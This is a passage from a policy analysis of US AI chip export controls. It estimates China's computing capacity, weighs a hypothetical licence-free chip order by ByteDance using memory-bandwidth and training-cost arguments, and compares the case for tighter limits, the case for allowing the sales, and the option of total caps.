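| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 870,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity rented by Chinese companies, 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 |

The Horinger estimate comes from Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the servers could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a year's order of the middle design could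 provide anywhere from one to four times Horinger's computing power.

Cottier and Bye also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March. They count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100. A 910B counts as about 0.3, on the rough assumption that it is a little under half as fast as a 910C, which joins two similar dies. Together the chips have the computing power of about 870,000 H100s.

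Авдеев (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports that the foreign cloud capacity available to China is 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will be 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding the 2026 figure to Huawei's sales gives 1.9 million. This sum omits the Nvidia GPUs in Chinese data centers and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, so China's real total is higher, and the middle design would add at most 8% to it. The 2.8 million forecast predates the November restrictions on remote access and now looks too high. Having less foreign cloud capacity would make any chip ByteDance can own outright more valuable.

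Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the US site will grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million by early 2027. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A million licence-free chips in one place would have been the largest data center in January 2025, but MediaTek could not deliver them before about 2029. If the trend continued until then, the largest site would have over 20 million H100-equivalents, and ByteDance's order would equal less than 1% of that. If the doubling time were 14 months, the order would equal about 3%.

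### Why TPP understates the chip's value for inference

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit as Epoch AI but cautions that operations per second are not enough to judge a chip. Text generation shows why. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory. With a single user, the arithmetic takes much less time than the reading, so the speed limit is:

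Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read

The example model has 20 billion parameters, all used for every token. Stored at 8 bits each, they occupy 20 gigabytes. The table compares an H100 with Chip A, the hypothetical licence-free chip from the discussion of export rules, fitted with either one or four HBM3 stacks. Chip A performs 290 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

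| | Chip A, one stack | Chip A, four stacks | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,320 | 2,320 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 819 | 3,276 | 3,350 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 41 | 164 | 168 |
| Most tokens per second if only arithmetic mattered | 7,250 | 7,250 | 49,475 |

With four stacks, chip A writes almost as quickly as an H100 that has nearly seven times its TPP.

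But companies use each chip to serve many users at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each user, which takes more arithmetic but little extra reading. Each token needs about 40 billion operations, or two per parameter. Chip A reaches its arithmetic limit at about 44 simultaneous users (7,250 ÷ 164), and the H100 reaches its limit at about 295. The two chips are nearly equal up to 44 users, and from 295 users the H100 produces almost seven times as many tokens.

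Doubao is popular enough to fill large batches, which would reduce the benefit ByteDance gets from the fast memory. Some benefit would remain because the chip also has to store and reread each user's conversation, and long conversations can fill the memory before the batch is large enough to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A million four-stack chips would be equivalent to about 147,000 H100s if arithmetic were the limit and 980,000 if memory bandwidth were. For text generation, the figure lies between the two. If each chip had only one stack, the most allowed under the memory limits Intel described to its customers, the upper figure would fall to 244,000.

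Reading a prompt is usually limited by arithmetic instead, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. AI agents read a lot, so they need both kinds of capacity. ByteDance could use faster chips to read prompts and MediaTek's to write answers. This division of work is called disaggregated serving, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, lists it among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to scarce hardware.

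The memory would be valuable in itself. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. If each stack holds 24 gigabytes, one year's order of a million four-stack chips would bring ByteDance 96 million gigabytes. That is 62% of the roughly 154 million gigabytes on all the 910Bs (64 gigabytes each) and 910Cs (128 gigabytes each) that Huawei had sold by March 2026. The order would equal only about 17% of those chips' arithmetic speed, so judging the purchase by TPP would miss most of what ByteDance was getting.

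### Why many slow chips are a poor way to train a large model

ByteDance would need about 680,000 of chip A to match the arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s. When a company trains a model, each group of chips works through part of the data, and then all the groups combine their results before the next step. Using more chips requires more network links and switches. It also leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do before each time the groups combine results, so the chip spends a larger share of its time waiting.

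Using more chips also makes breakdowns more frequent. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Matching that cluster would take 112,000 chip As. If each were as likely to fail as an H100, interruptions would occur about every 27 minutes. Engineers can limit the damage by saving progress often and keeping spare machines ready, but both take time or money.

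Power is also a problem. An H20, which has about the same TPP as chip A, can draw 400 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. Matching one H100 would take nearly seven such chips, which would use almost four times as much electricity. A newer manufacturing process would reduce the difference. At 400 watts each, a million chips would draw 400 megawatts, not counting other processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site's current computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Cottier and Bye describe energy as abundant in China, so ByteDance could probably find the power there more easily than in Hong Kong.

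Software may be the hardest part. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the next model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In September 2026, DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for inference but none for training, according to TechNode (2026). A first-generation ByteDance chip would start with fewer tools and fewer experienced users than Huawei's chips have.

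None of this makes training impossible. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and will train its GLM models there. Inference chips can also help with training indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many trial answers, which is inference, and then learns from their scores. ByteDance could generate the answers on MediaTek's chips and save its H200s for updating the model's parameters.

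### The case for tighter limits

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. He argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the lasting US advantage was total computing power, which determines how widely a country can use AI. If he is right, a limit on each chip does not protect that advantage, because a rich company can buy more chips.

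In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire wrote that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. To match the arithmetic speed of those H200s, ByteDance would need about 20 million chips that need no export licence. At the brokerage's prices, the 20 million chips would cost $400–500 billion.

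The limits therefore make it very expensive to accumulate computing power. At $20,000 to $25,000 per chip, ByteDance would pay $132,000 to $165,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting buildings or servers. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the whole data center. The gap nearly disappears if the buyer cares about memory bandwidth, because ByteDance could match the bandwidth of one H100 for about the price of a single chip A with four memory stacks.

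The rules would also allow other companies to place similar orders. If Alibaba and Tencent each bought a million similar chips, they and ByteDance would together add about 455,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than half the combined arithmetic speed of all the 910Bs and 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

The argument about scarce foundry output is stronger than the one about accumulation. The density limit makes licence-free chips use silicon inefficiently. One H100-equivalent takes about 5,000 square millimetres of silicon in the middle design, compared with 814 in an H100. A million chips would use around 14,000 wafers if none of the dies were faulty, and the same wafers could hold about 900,000 dies the size of an H100's. If TSMC would otherwise have used those wafers to make fast chips for American customers, those customers would lose about six H100-equivalents for every one that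 ByteDance gained.

Under the January 2026 policy, a company applying to sell H200s to China must certify that production for China won't divert foundry capacity, according to BIS. MediaTek would not have to certify this for a chip that needs no licence. The loss to American customers would be smaller if TSMC expanded enough by 2029, or if ByteDance used spare capacity at Samsung. But high-bandwidth memory and packaging may be in short supply even if wafers aren't.

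### The case for allowing the sales

Supporters of controlled chip sales to China have mostly focused on Nvidia's chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should withhold its best chips but sell China enough to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January 2026 that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chips would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

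The best-known advocate was Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes him as a former chief executive and the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving him. The scandal may have reduced political support for the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

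The claim about keeping the best chips back is correct for arithmetic. Cottier and Bye value Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5 H100s, 16 times as much as the middle design, and the gap will grow as long as Nvidia improves its chips and BIS leaves the cut-offs unchanged. The claim is much weaker for memory, because the B300's bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second is only 2.4 times that of chip A with four stacks.

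The claim about American technology applies poorly to a MediaTek chip. Most of the $20–25 billion would go to MediaTek and its Asian suppliers, and ByteDance would write software for its own chip instead of for Nvidia's CUDA. ByteDance's engineers could later have a Chinese foundry make chips with the same architecture. But American companies would still sell some design software and manufacturing equipment, and if ByteDance couldn't buy from MediaTek, it might switch from CUDA to Huawei's platform anyway.

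The sale would hardly have slowed Chinese chipmakers in 2026, since they can't meet the demand they already have. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. With domestic supply that short, a foreign chip would mostly add to China's supply. By 2029, Chinese memory production should be much larger, and a $20 billion order could take substantial business from Huawei or Cambricon. But Beijing would then also have the most reason to block the purchase, so the sale is least likely when it would do the most to slow Chinese chipmakers.

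### A total cap or a memory limit

BIS could cap the total computing power that each Chinese company buys, much as the November rule does for data centers with controlled chips. A million chips of the middle design would have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, 200 times that rule's threshold.

A total cap would address Heim's concern directly, but to enforce it, BIS would have to know how many chips of every kind each company owned or rented, including through subsidiaries. ChinaTalk argues that the government can't know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. A cap that included Chinese-made chips would be even harder to enforce, because Huawei has no reason to report its sales to Washington.

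A limit on memory bandwidth would be easier to check, since a laboratory can measure it on a single chip. It would also cover most of the inference capability that TPP doesn't measure. The drawback for the policy's supporters would be commercial, because ByteDance would have much less reason to buy a chip with one memory stack and more reason to wait for Huawei's chips.
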